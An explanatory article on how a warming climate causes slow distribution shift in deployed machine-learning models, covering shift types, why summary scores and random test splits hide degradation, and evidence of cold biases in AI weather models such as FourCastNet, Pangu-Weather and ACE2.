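# Climate Change as a Slow Distribution Shift in Deployed Machine-Learning Models

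## What is slow distribution shift, and how does a changing climate cause it?

Slow distribution shift is a gradual change, over years, in the data a machine-learning model receives after training. Developers train a model by showing it past cases with the right answers and adjusting its internal numbers until its own answers come close, then use it on new cases. A weather service or a maker of satellite maps may keep one version running for years. The model's internal numbers stay fixed during that time, but its inputs come from a warming climate in which spring arrives earlier and the hottest days get hotter.

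A rule fitted to the past works on new cases for a statistical reason. Training drives down the average error over n past cases, the "empirical risk":

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ the input in case i, yᵢ the right answer (the label), and L a penalty for the gap between f(xᵢ) and yᵢ. Users care about the "true risk", the average penalty over the cases the model will meet in use. With enough examples, the average penalty on the training examples comes close to the true risk, but only if past and future cases come from the same distribution, written P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and answer. Distribution shift occurs when they come from different distributions. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call the new data out-of-distribution and add that a model trained in this way will perform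 poorly on them. That is a little too strong, since a shift towards easy cases can lower the error, but after a shift there is no longer a guarantee that the training average will be close to the true risk.

### Two things that can change

The joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and either can move.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes, so some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a model might predict tomorrow's temperature from today's maps of pressure, wind, moisture and temperature. In a warmer climate, maps showing high temperatures appear more often, but a given map is still followed by much the same weather the next day.

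In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. For example, Tamang and colleagues mention that models predicting electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity commonly fail when the climate changes or renewable energy spreads. Once households have bought air conditioners, they use more power on a humid 30 °C afternoon than they did before. Rooftop solar panels, by contrast, reduce what the same houses take from the grid at noon.

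Terminology in this field is inconsistent. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses "distributional shift" for a change in P(Y|X) alone, whereas the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls any change in P(X) "covariate drift" and reserves "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(Y|X) stays the same. The pure sense is the useful one for climate, because it distinguishes a model that needs more examples of hot days from one that has learned a rule that is no longer true.

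Even then, the line between the two depends on what the developers chose to feed the model. Suppose a fire-risk model receives temperature and wind but not soil moisture. Write C for the missing variable. The answer the model ought to give is an average over everything it cannot observe:

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, C = c) · P(C = c|X)

If soils dry out, P(C|X) changes, and a windy day at 30 °C carries more risk than before, even though fire behaves the same way for given heat, wind and dryness. Barboza and colleagues prove that when hidden variables influence both the input and the outcome, the observed link between the two can change while the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. Soil moisture could realistically be such a variable. Global soils were drier on average in 2025 than in any other year since the satellite record began in 1991, according to the Met Office's *Rising greenhouse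 gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils*. Adding soil moisture to the model's inputs turns this concept shift back into a covariate shift, which more data can correct.

### Sudden, recurring and slow change

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on simulating changing data streams, sorts them into four patterns. An abrupt drift happens in a single time step, as when one satellite replaces another. In a gradual drift, the old and new regimes coexist for a while before the new one takes over. An incremental drift changes the data slightly at every step, and a recurrent drift brings back an old regime.

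The seasons cause recurrent drift, which rarely causes problems for a model trained on several full years of data, because each January's inputs resemble those of earlier Januaries. Slow drift is incremental and occurs on top of this seasonal cycle. Each July resembles the last, but the average July of this decade is warmer than that of the decade before. According to the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023), such drift is hard to detect between neighbouring data points because the rate of change is very low.

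Temperature records show how hard it is to distinguish a slow shift from year-to-year variation. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) tracks the temperature of the hottest day of the year, averaged over all land except Antarctica. It rose by 0.49 °C between the decades 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, but fell by 0.54 °C between 2024 and 2025. This ordinary one-year drop was larger than the decade's warming, so anyone comparing only those two years would have concluded that the trend was toward cooling. The timing of plant growth is just as noisy. According to *First blooms of the 2025 spring season were earlier than average* (2025), a cool March in Baudette, Minnesota, may have delayed the first leaves by five days, and then a warm April brought the flowers out six days early.

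### A higher mean

Climate change most simply affects a model's inputs by raising average temperatures. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025 (likely range 1.1 to 1.7 °C) and is increasing by 0.27 °C a decade (range 0.2 to 0.4 °C). The observed temperature in 2025, which also reflects natural variability, was about 1.43 °C above the same baseline, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) report *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026). The WMO ranks 2015 to 2025 as the eleven hottest years on record.

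Few deployed models operate in global average conditions, though, and regional change is often faster. Forster and colleagues find that land warmed by 1.81 °C and the ocean by 1.03 °C from 1850–1900 to 2016–2025. Europe has warmed by 0.56 °C a decade over the last 30 years, according to the official European climate report, as cited in Down To Earth's *Europe recorded widespread impacts of warming in 2025* (2026). At that rate, a model trained on years centred on 2000 and still running in 2025 was working in a Europe about 1.4 °C warmer than in its average training example.

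Some of this warming only moves climates already in the training data to new places. The Met Office's *Climate extremes are becoming the new ‘normal’ for the UK* (2026) reports that annual temperatures in the Vale of York today are similar to those in Greater London in 1961–1990. A model trained on data from the whole country has examples of that climate from London, so it may cope if it does not rely too heavily on location. The problem is worse in south-east England, which is reaching temperatures with no precedent in Britain. In the 1980s, an annual average of 11 °C was virtually unknown in the UK; by 2025, almost a fifth of the land surface reached it.

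### Changed seasons

Warming also shifts the seasons. *Accelerating Lengthening of Summers*, from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, summarises a study that defined a location's summer as the period when temperatures exceed its typical peak-summer level from 1961–1990. Between 1990 and 2023, summer lengthened by 5 to 7 days a decade in inland areas of the midlatitudes. Because the threshold is fixed, a higher mean temperature lengthens summer almost automatically, so this is partly the first route again. But the study also found more abrupt transitions between seasons, which a uniform rise in temperature does not obviously explain. The heat that accumulates over a summer on Northern Hemisphere land has risen more than three times faster since 1990 than it did from 1961 to 1990, according to UBC Magazine's *Summer is getting longer*.

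The growing season in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics has lengthened by up to two days a decade since the 1950s, according to *Summary for Policymakers*, the 2021 digest of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) by Allan, Arias and colleagues. Climate Central, an American research group, reports a faster change across 173 US cities, where the freeze-free season grew by an average of 21 days between 1970 and 2025, or nearly four days a decade. The two measures differ, and some of the urban increase may come from the cities themselves, since paving and buildings hold heat.

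The timing of plant life, or phenology, closely follows temperature in cool climates. Hazel in the UK flowered 9.7 days earlier in 2024 than its average since 1999, according to the Met Office's *Climate change impacting the natural world*. The Woodland Trust's *State of the UK Climate in 2024* reports that 12 of 13 spring events came early that year, and that hazel flowering advanced significantly from 1999 to 2024. The hazel trend is better evidence of drift than the early events of 2024, because a single warm spring can bring a dozen events forward at once.

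For a model that takes the date as an input, all of this is concept shift, because 1 May now corresponds to a later stage of growth than it used to.

### Changed vegetation and land cover

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Sectoral Fact Sheet Terrestrial Freshwater Ecosystems* reports that vegetation has become greener globally since the early 1980s, and that many land species have moved towards the poles and up mountainsides over the last century. Fire changes vegetation faster, and in 2025 wildfires in Europe burnt the largest area on record, according to the WMO's *European State of the Climate 2025* (2026).

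These changes affect a land-mapping model in different ways. When a forest grows greener, the input changes but the correct label is still "forest". When a forest burns and grows back as scrub, the correct label changes too, and a good model should predict it from the new image. A wood that comes into leaf two weeks early is harder to classify, because on a given date it may now resemble a crop that the model learned to recognise by its early green.

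### New extremes

Allan and colleagues conclude that since the 1950s, hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense over most land regions, while cold extremes have become rarer and milder. They also find that heavy downpours have become more frequent and more intense over most of the land with enough data to judge. Forster and colleagues find that the average number of marine heatwave days a year rose from 36 in 2007–2016 to 58 in 2016–2025. Local changes can be much larger than global ones. The Met Office reports that the hottest day of the year was over 4.5 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in 1961–1990 across a band of England from Kent to Lincolnshire, and that the number of days above 30 °C in Greater London more than quadrupled.

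A small shift in the mean changes the frequency of extreme days proportionally more than that of ordinary days, partly because of the shape of the distribution. Suppose that summer temperatures at some location follow a bell curve, and that a day counts as hot if it is more than two standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). Then 2.3% of days are hot, or about two in a 92-day summer. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation and nothing else changes, the old threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the new mean, and the share of hot days almost triples to 6.7%, or about six a summer. The share of days above the old three-standard-deviation mark grows more than fourfold, from 0.13% to 0.62%. The share within one standard deviation of the old mean falls only from 68% to 62%.

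The time it takes for the mean temperature to shift by half a standard deviation depends on how much temperatures vary. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the mean must rise by 1.5 °C, which takes about 27 years at Europe's recent pace. Seasonal averages vary less. If their standard deviation is 1 °C, the mean must rise by only 0.5 °C, which takes about nine years. A model that uses seasonal averages can therefore leave its training range sooner than one that uses daily temperatures.

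Real temperatures do not follow the curve exactly, and their spread can change as well as their mean. In parts of south-east England, the hottest day of the year has warmed three times as much as the annual mean. A uniform shift in the whole year's temperatures could not produce that difference. If the spread in the example grows by a tenth while the mean rises, 8.6% of days are hot instead of 6.7%.

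Changes in rainfall and river flow are harder to establish. Forster and colleagues find little consistency among global datasets of rainfall over land, and cite an estimate that only 13.4% of the land surface meets the WMO's requirements for monitoring annual precipitation. High flows in British rivers have clearly increased nationally, but trends in low flows over six decades are patchy and rarely significant. A flood model and a drought model for the same river may therefore face quite different amounts of drift.

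### The models and the data behind them

Instrument readings of the atmosphere have gaps, which a reanalysis fills. It starts with a short forecast from a physics-based model, then corrects it using readings from ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites, giving more weight to the more reliable readings. The corrected state becomes the starting point for the next short forecast, and the process repeats through the decades. ERA5, the fifth-generation reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), covers the whole globe hour by hour from 1940 on a grid of about 31 km. The figures above for the hottest day of the year in the latest decade come from ERA5. Where readings are scarce, ERA5 depends more on the forecast model and less on observation.

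A physics-based weather model solves the equations for air motion, heat and moisture step by step through time. It represents clouds and other processes too small for its grid with approximate formulas, which scientists tune against observations. These tuned formulas may be less accurate in a warmer climate, although the equations still hold.

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on pairs of atmospheric states from ERA5, often six hours apart, to predict the second from the first. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, it runs forty times, using each output as the next input. The network conserves energy and mass only as far as its training data or design makes it do so. Researchers have also tested whether such models' forecasts are biased towards the cooler years in their training data. A climate emulator uses the same method to simulate years or decades, so small errors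 at each step can grow over thousands of steps.

Forecasters usually rely on an ensemble rather than a single run. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time that start from slightly different conditions or use slightly different versions of the model. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed 35 °C, the estimated chance of exceeding that temperature is 20%. Forecasters can test this by checking many cases with the same estimate, where the temperature should exceed 35 °C about one time in five.

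Satellite land-cover classifiers assign each pixel of an image to a class such as cropland, forest or built-up land, using its brightness in several bands of visible and infrared light. Many use a series of images through the year, because crops such as winter wheat and maize look alike when fully green but turn green in different months. The labels come from people who visited the site or interpreted detailed pictures of it, usually in a single year.

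### Changes that resemble climate drift

A model's inputs or scores can drift for reasons unrelated to climate. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) distinguish two sources of shift. The first is change in the world, such as the arrival of electric scooters, whose riders would generally be classed as pedestrians by a detector trained without examples of them. The second is change in the data, such as when sensors age. Both occur in environmental monitoring. A replacement satellite with slightly different colour bands produces a jump on a known date, which is easy to look for, but a sensor that slowly loses sensitivity can make a landscape appear to be slowly getting less green.

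Changes in data processing can alter estimates of past warming. When Forster and colleagues moved to a new version of HadCRUT, a standard temperature dataset, their estimate of historical warming dropped slightly. An earlier revision had a larger effect. Allan and colleagues explain that between the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 assessments, the estimate of warming to date rose by 0.19 °C because the world had warmed further, and by about another 0.1 °C because of better methods and new datasets. The second amount is roughly a third of the total increase and equals nearly four years of warming at the present pace. Some apparent trends in a reanalysis may also reflect the instruments, because the supply of satellite readings has grown enormously since the 1970s.

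Land-use decisions change land cover directly. When a farmer replaces wheat with solar panels or a town builds on its meadows, a classifier has to label scenes that were not in its training set. Climate sometimes influences these decisions, as when growers switch to a drought-tolerant crop, so shifts caused by land use cannot always be clearly separated from those caused by climate.

Revised labels are the easiest to overlook because the land itself doesn't have to change. If an agency raises the minimum tree cover for forest from 10% to 30%, woodland with 20% cover no longer counts as forest. The model's measured accuracy then falls on the same images because the correct labels have changed. This meets the formal definition of concept shift, although the weather didn't cause it.

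## Why can a model get worse without anyone noticing?

Operators usually judge a deployed model by a few summary scores, and those scores can stay almost the same while the model gets worse. This happens partly because of how the scores are calculated and partly because of how people choose test data.

### A small bias inside a large error

Weather centres often summarise forecast errors by their root mean square error (RMSE): they square each error, average the squares and take the square root. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, show that the square of this score is the sum of two parts:

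RMSE² = (standard deviation of the errors)² + (mean error)²

The mean error, or bias, would grow if a model trained on a cooler climate kept predicting temperatures slightly too low. Individual errors scatter around that mean mostly because weather is hard to predict.

Suppose a model's temperature errors have a standard deviation of 2 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius) and no bias, and the model then develops a cold bias of 0.35 K. Its RMSE rises from 2 K to √(2² + 0.35²) = 2.03 K, about 1.5%. A year of daily forecasts is too short to establish such a small rise, because even if the 365 errors were independent and followed a bell curve, chance alone would typically move the yearly RMSE by about 0.07 K. Chance would typically move the yearly mean error by about 0.10 K, so the 0.35 K bias would stand out. Real errors on neighbouring days are correlated, which makes both the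 RMSE and the mean error less certain, but plotting the mean error is still far more likely to reveal the bias than tracking only the RMSE.

How much a bias raises the RMSE depends on the region. Bonavita and Geer note that in the tropics, where errors grow slowly, changes in bias can outweigh everything else that contributes to the RMSE. If the errors scatter by only 0.5 K, the same bias raises the RMSE by 22%.

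The change in RMSE also depends on the model's initial bias. Haiden's (2026) slides on ECMWF's forecasts show that bias already contributes substantially to the RMSE of near-surface temperature in some areas. If the model in the example started out 1 K too cold, another 0.35 K of cold drift would raise its RMSE by 8%. If it started out 0.5 K too warm, the same drift would cancel most of that bias and lower the RMSE. Haiden also finds that the biases vary strongly with the season, so a cold bias in summer and a warm one in winter could cancel in the annual mean.

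### Rare cases in a large average

An average over all days gives little weight to the unusual ones. Suppose a forecast's RMSE is 2 K on every kind of day, then doubles to 4 K on the hottest 2% of days, when people most need a heat warning. The overall RMSE becomes √(0.98 × 2² + 0.02 × 4²) = 2.06 K, a rise of only 3%.

Global averages hide regional differences. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) breaks down the errors of six AI weather models by country, region, national income, and land or water, using forecasts for 2020, a year outside all six models' training data. Every model had uneven errors on all four measures, and the gaps widened quickly in forecasts more than three days ahead. At 12 hours, most of the models did worst in low-income countries, but by 48 hours all six had larger errors in richer ones, perhaps because many rich countries lie in the midlatitudes, where the weather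 is more changeable.

The study covers only one year, so it cannot show whether any of these gaps are growing. But forecasts for a country like France could get much worse with almost no effect on a global score, because France covers about 0.1% of the Earth's surface.

### Tests that leave out the future

Developers hold back part of their data to test a model on cases that were not used to train it. If they pick those cases at random from several years of records, every year ends up in both the training and the test data. The test then measures only how well the model fills gaps in the years it was trained on, and gives no information about how it will perform in later years.

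Random splits are common even for data that change over time. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare models on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Of the datasets without other faults, 53 were collected over time and so may drift, but only 15 include the dates needed for a test on later data. The team then assembled eight dated datasets, including one for predicting temperature, and found that methods ranked differently on later data than on randomly chosen data. For example, XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead on later data.

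A study of cattle illustrates how misleading a random split can be. In *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost to recognise whether beef cattle on a German pasture were lying or standing, using data from movement collars, stomach sensors and a nearby weather station. Observers recorded the true posture minute by minute on nine days in summer 2024 and three days in August 2025. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives lying and standing equal weight and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier.

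| Test data | All sensors | Collar only |
|---|---|---|
| Random minutes from 2024 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Groups of unseen animals, 2024 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| One unseen animal at a time, 2024 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Unseen animals, 2025 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The 2025 test differed in both the animals and the year. The two bottom rows are the best way to separate these effects, because each averages the model's scores on individual animals it had never seen. With all sensors, the score falls by 0.40 between these rows, so unfamiliar animals cannot explain most of the loss.

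Uka and colleagues also trained a second classifier to tell whether a minute of sensor data came from 2024 or 2025. It reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. This means it would correctly order a random pair of minutes, one from each year, 99% of the time. With movement data alone, the ROC-AUC was 0.69. The inputs in 2025 were therefore very different from those in 2024, and testing on a random split of the 2024 data could not have shown how the model would handle them.

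This is not evidence of climate drift, though. There were only twelve recording days, so a classifier can separate the years largely by the weather on those days. The 2025 postures were also inherently harder to distinguish.

Testing on later years avoids the problem. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires developers to train on 1979–2014 and tests their models on 2015–2024. Developers also need a validation set, which they use to choose between versions of a model before the final test. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) points out that validation years between the training and test years are closer to the training data than the test years are. Developers may then pick a version that copes with a small shift but not a larger one. The paper proposes a different way of splitting by time, which gave more stable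 results on the TabReD data than random validation sets but about the same average performance. The final test data should still come from later years, but the validation data may not need to.

### Seasons larger than the trend

Suppose a location's average temperature follows a smooth curve from 0 °C in January to 20 °C in July. At Europe's recent rate of 0.56 °C a decade, ten years of warming is less than 3% of that seasonal range. Global temperatures in 2023–2025 averaged more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 level, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *2025 was the third warmest year on record* (2026). The location in this example warms by 1.5 °C in about nine days in mid-April.

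An operator who compares each month's inputs with the whole training set has to allow differences of 10 °C from the average to avoid an alarm every January and July. Half a degree of drift then goes unnoticed. Errors also vary with the seasons. If a model's RMSE ranges from 1.5 K in summer to 2.5 K in winter, the 1 K difference is about thirty times the 0.03 K that the bias added in the earlier example.

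Comparing each July only with earlier Julys removes the seasonal cycle, but it allows only one comparison a year. It also doesn't remove the ordinary variation between years. For the temperature of the hottest day of the year, that variation has recently been larger than a decade of warming.

### Wrong or late answers

Every test needs labels, and in weather forecasting the labels often come from another model. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that ERA5 is both a standard reference for checking forecasts and the main training data for many AI weather models. The paper repeated some tests with analyses, or estimates of the current weather, from ECMWF's operational forecasting system and got broadly consistent results.

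The choice of reference mattered more in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). AI models clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based model on heat extremes when judged against the operational analysis, but when judged against ERA5, the result depended on the score used. One reason is that ERA5 smooths out temperature differences in mountains, so a model that correctly reproduces them is counted as wrong.

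Thermometers are an independent check. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared AI weather models with 458 weather stations in India during the monsoon, as well as with ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts. The errors were consistently largest against the stations, and for 15-day forecasts they were about twice the errors against ERA5. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a station measures one spot and a model predicts an average over a grid cell.

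For slow drift, the greater concern is an error in the trend. *AIMIP Phase 1* acknowledges that observations only poorly constrain some of ERA5's climate trends. If ERA5 understated the warming in some region, a model with the same error would score well there while its forecasts moved away from the real temperature. Researchers do find errors in ERA5, and *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) concerns one they found with the help of an AI weather model. Bonavita and Geer recommend checking against independent observations when new instruments change the reference.

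Labels can also come late. A three-day weather forecast can be checked after three days, but the operator of a land-cover map may wait years for the next field survey. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a paper on fraud detection, Solozobov (2026) calls this wait the "blind period". Statistical detectors can monitor the inputs in the meantime, but they cannot find a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

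### Do the most accurate models age fastest?

Developers who can't measure future performance might choose the model with the best score on held-out data from the training period. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested whether models chosen this way keep performing well over time. The models had to predict the sex of the person in a portrait from an American high-school yearbook (1905–2013), the star rating of an Amazon product review (2014–2023) and the subject areas of a scientific paper from its summary (2000–2025).

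For each collection the researchers divided the timeline into periods and filled in a matrix. The entry M_ij is the score of a model trained on all data up to period i and tested on period j. For the portraits and papers, where a higher score is better, they summarised the matrix as follows:

current score = average of M_ii
future score = average of M_ij over all j > i
decay = current score − future score

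On the portraits, the models that did best on current data lost the most accuracy. The large convolutional network, which builds its answer from small local patterns in the image, fell from about 93% to 79.0%, a loss of 13.7 percentage points. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, lost only 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti also tested encoders that other researchers had trained on large image collections, leaving them unchanged apart from a new final layer. These encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

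Holzinger and Colletti attribute the loss to the convolutional networks picking up fine details that separate the sexes well in one era but less well in the next. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the answers fit this explanation. As the training data grew from 1950 to 1970, a convolutional network came to depend on two small spots around the eyes, while a perceptron used the whole frame. The maps do not prove that those details caused the loss.

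The paper concludes that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use. The perceptron's accuracy fell less than the convolutional network's, from about 69% to 62.3%, but the convolutional network was still nearly 17 points more accurate on future years. The perceptron also had less accuracy to lose, because guessing gives 50% on this task. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, while the convolutional network lost 32%. The leading models stayed ahead until the gap between training and testing became very long, and by then all the models were close to guessing.

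The decay also reflects both drift and the difficulty of each year's portraits. Of the 21 models trained on data up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978. The large convolutional network scored 85.9% on 1978 and 91.4% on later years. The 1978 portraits were probably difficult, since the same design scored 97.1% on the 1944 portraits when trained on data up to 1944.

The other two collections only partly support a trade-off. On the reviews, recurrent networks, which read text word by word, fitted current data very well and lost the most. On average, though, they still predicted future ratings slightly better than the simplest networks, which ignore word order. On the papers, the models trained for the task had nearly equal scores and lost similar amounts. Holzinger and Colletti caution that they did not match the designs for size, and that the smallest versions of several designs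 lost less on the portraits than the larger ones.

Held-out accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guide to which model will do best later, but a poor guide to how much accuracy that model will lose. The 2021 paper *Accuracy on the Line* supports the first claim. It found that models with higher held-out accuracy also tended to do better on shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs.

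But that pattern can fail for part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained almost 3,000 models on images from wildlife cameras at three locations and tested them at a fourth. Across all the test images, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.89. They then searched for a subset where the correlation reversed, and found one with 16% of the images and a correlation of −0.77. This subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining images, such as those of bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, looked more like the training data. Because the researchers searched for the subset deliberately, the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are. But they confirmed the reversal on models they had not used in the search,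 and random subsets did not show it.

In the cattle study, the version with all sensors scored highest in every 2024 test but lower than the collar-only version in 2025. That final difference of 0.05 is small compared with the variation between animals, so it is safer to conclude that the extra sensors stopped helping than that they made the model worse. Weather readings helped the model in 2024, probably partly because they identified the particular days when the herd was lying down.

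Environmental models that rely on such temporary associations could get worse over time, as the yearbook models did. A crop classifier that has learned what a field looks like on 1 May is a plausible example. A weather model is less likely to get worse in this way, because the physics of the atmosphere has not changed as hairstyles did over the twentieth century. Its main problem is more likely to be inputs that were rare or absent in its training data.

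## Are today's AI weather models tuned to an older, colder climate?

If warming makes AI weather models worse, the most direct sign should be forecasts that are too cold, because most of the training data come from colder years. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found this cold bias in all three models they tested. It is much less certain that old training data cause the bias. Landsberg and Barnes report no runs of the weather models on years inside the training period, where the bias should shrink or disappear if old data were the cause.

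### The winter cold bias

Two of the three are weather models. NVIDIA trained FourCastNet V2 Small on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on 1979 to 2017. Landsberg and Barnes examined forecasts for the five northern winters (December to February) between 2020 and 2025, about 25 years after the average training year. They compared the forecast daily mean air temperature two metres above the ground with ERA5 on all land except Antarctica and Greenland, so the global figures also include summer in Australia, South America and southern Africa.

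| Difference from ERA5 | FourCastNet | Pangu |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 2 days ahead | −0.35 K | −0.26 K |
| Mean, 9 days ahead | −0.45 K | −0.07 K |
| Hottest tenth, 9 days ahead | −0.91 K | −0.34 K |
| Coldest tenth, 9 days ahead | about 0 | +0.12 K |

The forecasts were too cold almost everywhere, except over Asia in Pangu's 9-day forecasts. Pangu's mean bias at nine days is small partly because regional errors cancel.

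To express the bias in years, Landsberg and Barnes looked for the five-year span of ERA5 that best matched the forecast temperatures. For both models, that span was 15 to 20 years earlier than the forecasts, and in the eastern United States it was 20 to 25 years earlier. As a check, they did the same with a "persistence" forecast, which repeats the ERA5 temperature from nine days before, and found that it best matched 2020–2025.

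These lags probably overstate the bias. Even at the global warming rate of 0.27 °C a decade, which is slower than the rate over land, 0.07 K is less than three years of warming. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the maps match each location separately, and no span after 2020–2025 is available for places where the forecast is too warm. If the global lag is an average of these local results, warm errors can't offset the cold errors that lengthen it, so a model with no mean bias could appear to be years behind.

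The third model, ACE2, is a climate emulator from the research institute Ai2 that takes sea surface temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentration as inputs. Its training data cover 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022, with an average year of about 1975. Landsberg and Barnes ran it five times from 1940 to 2020 and examined the winters of 1996–2010. ACE2 was 0.35 K too cold on average, so its temperatures again matched those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the eastern United States. The bias was 35% as large as the RMSE, so it made up about 12% of the squared error.

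### Does the training data pull forecasts towards its mean?

Landsberg and Barnes propose that it does. Developers train these models to keep the average error small. When today's weather does not settle what the weather will be in nine days, the safest forecast is close to the average outcome of similar training cases. If most of those cases come from a colder climate, that average is too cold. In its simplest form, the idea gives

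bias = −λ (T_now − T_train)

Here T_now is the mean temperature in the test period and T_train is the mean in the training data. λ is the strength of the pull toward the training mean, and it ranges from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the model always predicts the training mean, whatever its inputs).

This simple form does not fit the measurements. At the global rate, the climate warmed by about 0.7 K between 1997, FourCastNet's average training year, and the test period, so a bias of −0.45 K requires λ to be about 0.64. If daily temperatures at a location have a standard deviation of 3 K, the hottest tenth of days average about 5 K above the current mean and 6 K above the training mean. A pull of that strength would make forecasts for those days almost 4 K too cold, but the measured cold bias was 0.91 K. Faster warming over land reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. If there is a pull, it must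 affect the slow warming much more than day-to-day weather. That could happen if the network had learned each location's usual temperature as a fixed quantity.

Landsberg and Barnes's main evidence for a shortage of hot training examples is the larger bias on hot days. Without climate change, about 10% of the training data would be as hot as the hottest tenth of 2020–2025, and another 10% would be as cold as the coldest tenth. In FourCastNet's training data, 6.5% was that hot and 18.4% was that cold. In Pangu's, the shares were 7.1% and 17.4%.

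But ordinary smoothing explains the difference between hot and cold days equally well. Smoothed forecasts are less extreme than real weather, so they are too cool at the hot end and too warm at the cold end by similar amounts. If FourCastNet had a uniform bias of −0.45 K, its mean at nine days, and smoothing shifted each end by 0.45 K, the total bias would be −0.90 K for the hottest tenth and zero for the coldest. That is almost exactly what Landsberg and Barnes measured. For Pangu, a uniform bias of −0.11 K and smoothing of 0.23 K reproduce both ends, and its actual mean bias was −0.07 K. Smoothing leaves only the uniform bias unexplained, and a shortage of hot days in the training data wouldn't obviously cause that.

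ACE2 had the opposite pattern, with a larger cold bias on its coldest days. Landsberg and Barnes point out that over much of the Northern Hemisphere, the coldest winter temperatures warmed more than the hottest between 1940–1979 and 1980–2022. They found no such asymmetry within the weather models' training period. ACE2's cold bias was also largest in North America, Europe and Russia, where winters have warmed fastest, and smaller in the northern summer, which has warmed more slowly. This match in place and season is good evidence for a link with climate change, but it is weakened because winter temperatures in those regions are also the most variable, which leaves more room for errors of any kind. The explanation is also hard to refute, because it accounts for a bias that is larger on the hottest days in two models and on the coldest days in a third.

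ACE2's test years lie between its training years, which changes what the result can show. The emulator had trained on 2011–2022, a warmer period than 1996–2010, so unfamiliar warmth cannot explain why it was too cold. A pull towards the mean still could, because 56 of its 67 training years came before 1996. (Ai2 used 1996–2000 for validation, but Landsberg and Barnes found that leaving those years out hardly changed the bias.)

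### Forecasts that start from different data

Both weather models were trained on ERA5, and Landsberg and Barnes evaluated them against ERA5, but the forecasts started from a different analysis, produced by the US weather service's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). If the GFS analysis has colder air near the ground than ERA5, the forecasts start out too cold before the models have run.

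*Improved Forecasting of Near Surface Fields in the NCEP Operational Global Forecast* reports severe cold or warm biases in the two-metre temperatures forecast by GFS versions 14 and 15, and links them to how the system represents the land surface. These are forecast errors, but each starting analysis is built from a short forecast and can inherit some of its bias. According to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a small initial mismatch with the training data may grow as the model feeds its outputs back in, and the mismatch can matter more the longer a fixed model stays in use. One plausible reason is that weather centres keep upgrading their analyses, which would be a form of drift unrelated to climate.

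The mismatch also measurably reduces forecast accuracy. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes further training of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, on Canadian analyses from July 2019 to December 2021. When both versions started from the Canadian analysis, the fine-tuned one was significantly more accurate than the original. A control run with recent ERA5 data showed that some of the gain came simply from using newer data.

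Evidence from how the bias changes with lead time is mixed. Landsberg and Barnes found that both models were already too cold after one day. FourCastNet's bias generally grew after that, as it would if the network added some cooling at each step. Pangu's bias shrank, which is easier to explain if it came from the starting data and then faded, although the cancelling regional errors make this uncertain.

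The persistence forecast does not settle the question, because it used ERA5 temperatures from nine days earlier, not GFS temperatures. A direct check would compare the GFS starting fields with ERA5 for the same winters and subtract the difference. ACE2 does not have this problem, because its simulations started from ERA5 in January 1940 and had run for half a century, long enough to lose any trace of the starting weather. A mismatched start could therefore explain some or all of the cold bias in the weather models, but not in ACE2.

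### Heat waves before and after the end of training

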